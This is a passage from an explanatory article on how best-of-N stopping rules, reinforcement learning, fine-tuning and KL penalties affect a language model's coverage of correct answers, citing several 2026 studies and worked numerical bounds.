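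$$\ln N^* = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, N* is about 260. Nobody knows which answers are correct while the system is running, so Yano and colleagues fit two normal curves to the observed scores, assume that the higher one represents correct answers, and stop sampling when the number of draws is near the estimated N*. Stopping early also lowers the cost bound, because it lowers the multiplier. But the rule can only respond to errors common enough to affect the fit. If the model makes the crash trade once in 10,000 draws, there is a 97% chance that it won't appear in 260 draws.

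Developers usually train a language model further before using it, which can change its coverage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports one comparison using 1,024 answers to each of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a Qwen model gave at least one correct answer to 25 questions, up from 23, and a Gemma model did so for 18, down from 20. These differences are small, and one of Qwen's two gains rests on a single correct answer. *TailSFT* (2026) finds that standard fine-tuning on demonstrations sometimes loses more coverage than it gains. In all 11 such cases, a filtered form of fine-tuning preserved or improved coverage.

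Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the loss of coverage can be drastic. They measure coverage by the average number of draws needed to get an optimal answer, which is at most six for the base model in their example. A basic form of reinforcement learning then makes the optimal answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and progress stalls. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too weak to keep the optimal answer from becoming rare during training.

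Their remedy is to reset the reference, so that the penalty keeps the model close to its latest version instead of the original base. Each round can then use a strong penalty and still make progress. But this weakens the cost bound with every round, and the procedure doesn't limit the number of rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of about 1.44 per nat, one round can at most double an answer's probability. Ten rounds can multiply it by up to 1,024 relative to the original base, as much as a single round with a tenth of the penalty.
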